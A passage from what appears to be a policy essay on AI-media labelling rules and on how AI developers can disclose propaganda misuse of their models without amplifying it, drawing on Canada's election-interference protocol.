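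That estimate assumes that every viewer reads the label and every copy keeps it, but a screenshot may cut it off. Someone running a model on their own computer can also leave the output unmarked. Operators who steal news outlets' logos are unlikely to obey a disclosure law. If the people who mark their output are mostly honest users, the implied truth effect could make unmarked fakes more credible.

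In a letter about the Commission's draft guidelines on labelling duties, the European Broadcasting Union and other media bodies argue that the definition of "deepfake" is so broad that trusted media would have to label their content systematically (EBU, *European media call on the Commission to refrain from unhelpful labelling obligations*, 2026). Broadcasters have an interest in lighter duties, but experiments support part of their concern. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that labels on AI-made images also lowered belief in true claims, so widespread labels on accurate journalism could reduce trust in it.

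The legal objection is that one marking rule has to deal with too many problems. Verfassungsblog's *The Problems with “General Purpose AI Detectability”* (2026) points out that synthetic media raises separate difficulties for disinformation, scams and content moderation. It argues that the code answers several open questions sensibly but has a structural shortcoming it cannot escape. The difference between these uses matters for corrections too, because a platform looking for copies of a known fake needs a mark that software can read, while a voter needs to know whether the claim is true.

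Developers could mark everything invisibly and leave platforms to decide which posts need a visible label. Platforms could then limit one label, a warning that an image is AI-made and may mislead, to posts that someone has judged misleading. Wittenberg and colleagues tested that wording and found it more than twice as effective as "AI-generated" alone. It is still uncertain whether this two-stage system would work in practice, because that depends on how many of the invisible marks survive.

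### Reporting misuse without advertising it

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish reports about people who misuse their models, including propagandists. A report on propaganda is an unusual correction because most of its readers have never encountered the campaign it exposes. The developer has to choose how to describe the campaign's reach, how much detail to give and whether to reproduce any of the output.

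Reach is hard to describe. In April 2025, Anthropic reported that it had stopped an influence-for-hire operation that used its model, Claude, to run fake social media personas. Anthropic wrote that the Breakout Scale, which focuses on viral moments, did not suit operations that build relationships and join communities. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* responds to this criticism with a framework that also accounts for individual conversations between people and AI.

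Reporting a campaign as "Category One" plays it down, which gives a contractor nothing to use in seeking another contract. But that rating would understate a campaign whose personas spent months befriending 200 members of a local group. A developer could report how many people saw the posts and how many real people talked to the personas. It would need the platforms' help with both figures, because it can see the text its model wrote but often not what happened after someone posted it.

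Much of the case for disclosure is about accountability. The developer has records of what users asked its model to do, so unless it reports what it finds, outsiders can't judge whether the model is being misused or whether the company is dealing with it. Other companies also need to know, since an operator banned by one developer can move to another, and the accounts that post the material are on platforms neither controls. Researchers need examples to study how tactics change.

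Publicity can also do harm. The Social Design Agency collected press reports about its own work, and a developer's report can lead to more press coverage. A detailed account of how operators got round a model's safeguards may teach others to do it, and reproducing their best fakes introduces readers to the claims. Developers also have an incentive to publicise cases, since a dramatic report can make the company look vigilant and its models powerful.

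A developer can get most of the benefits of disclosure without publishing everything immediately. It can send account names and file marks to platforms the same day, warn the people shown in the fakes, and give full examples to researchers who agree not to repost them. The public version can describe behaviour in totals, such as "40 accounts posed as local news outlets, and no post drew more than 500 views". Readers then learn how the campaign worked and how small it was without seeing its false claims.

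Canada's election protocol is a model for timing corrections. A panel of senior officials decides during a campaign whether to warn the public about interference. Under the Government of Canada's *Key Considerations for Panel Decisions*, the panel weighs an incident's reach, lifespan and closeness to election day, and whether the information can correct itself or someone has already debunked it. A public announcement is the final option, after steps such as contacting platforms, political parties and communities at risk. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, an official called the effort to defuse incidents before they reached the threshold for an announcement "an important change in focus".

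Governments that hold back announcements during a campaign can still inform the public later. For the 2025 election, Government of Canada (2025) promised to inform citizens about incidents below the threshold, and its *Keeping Canada’s Election Free and Fair* says the panel publishes a report after each election. Canadian Press (2025) reports that the panel made no announcement during that campaign, and that a federal task force later described foreign interference as "small scale". This is weak evidence that the approach works, because small-scale interference might have done little harm under any policy.

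Delay also makes it easier to bury an embarrassing case, because a developer that decides for itself when a report is safe to publish can keep finding reasons to wait. It could instead commit in advance to a date, perhaps three months after the relevant vote, and let an outside body see the full file in the meantime. Monthly case totals, published on a fixed schedule, would show whether misuse was growing while the details stayed private. These recommendations are inferred, and developers could test them by randomly assigning minor cases to immediate or delayed reports, then counting the press coverage and the new accounts the operators open.

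Developers sometimes have to warn people without waiting for the totals or the deadline. If a developer finds that someone has used its model to clone a bank's telephone voice and is calling customers, those customers can protect themselves only if they know what to listen for. The developer can still leave the recording out of the warning and tell customers that the bank never asks for a password by phone.
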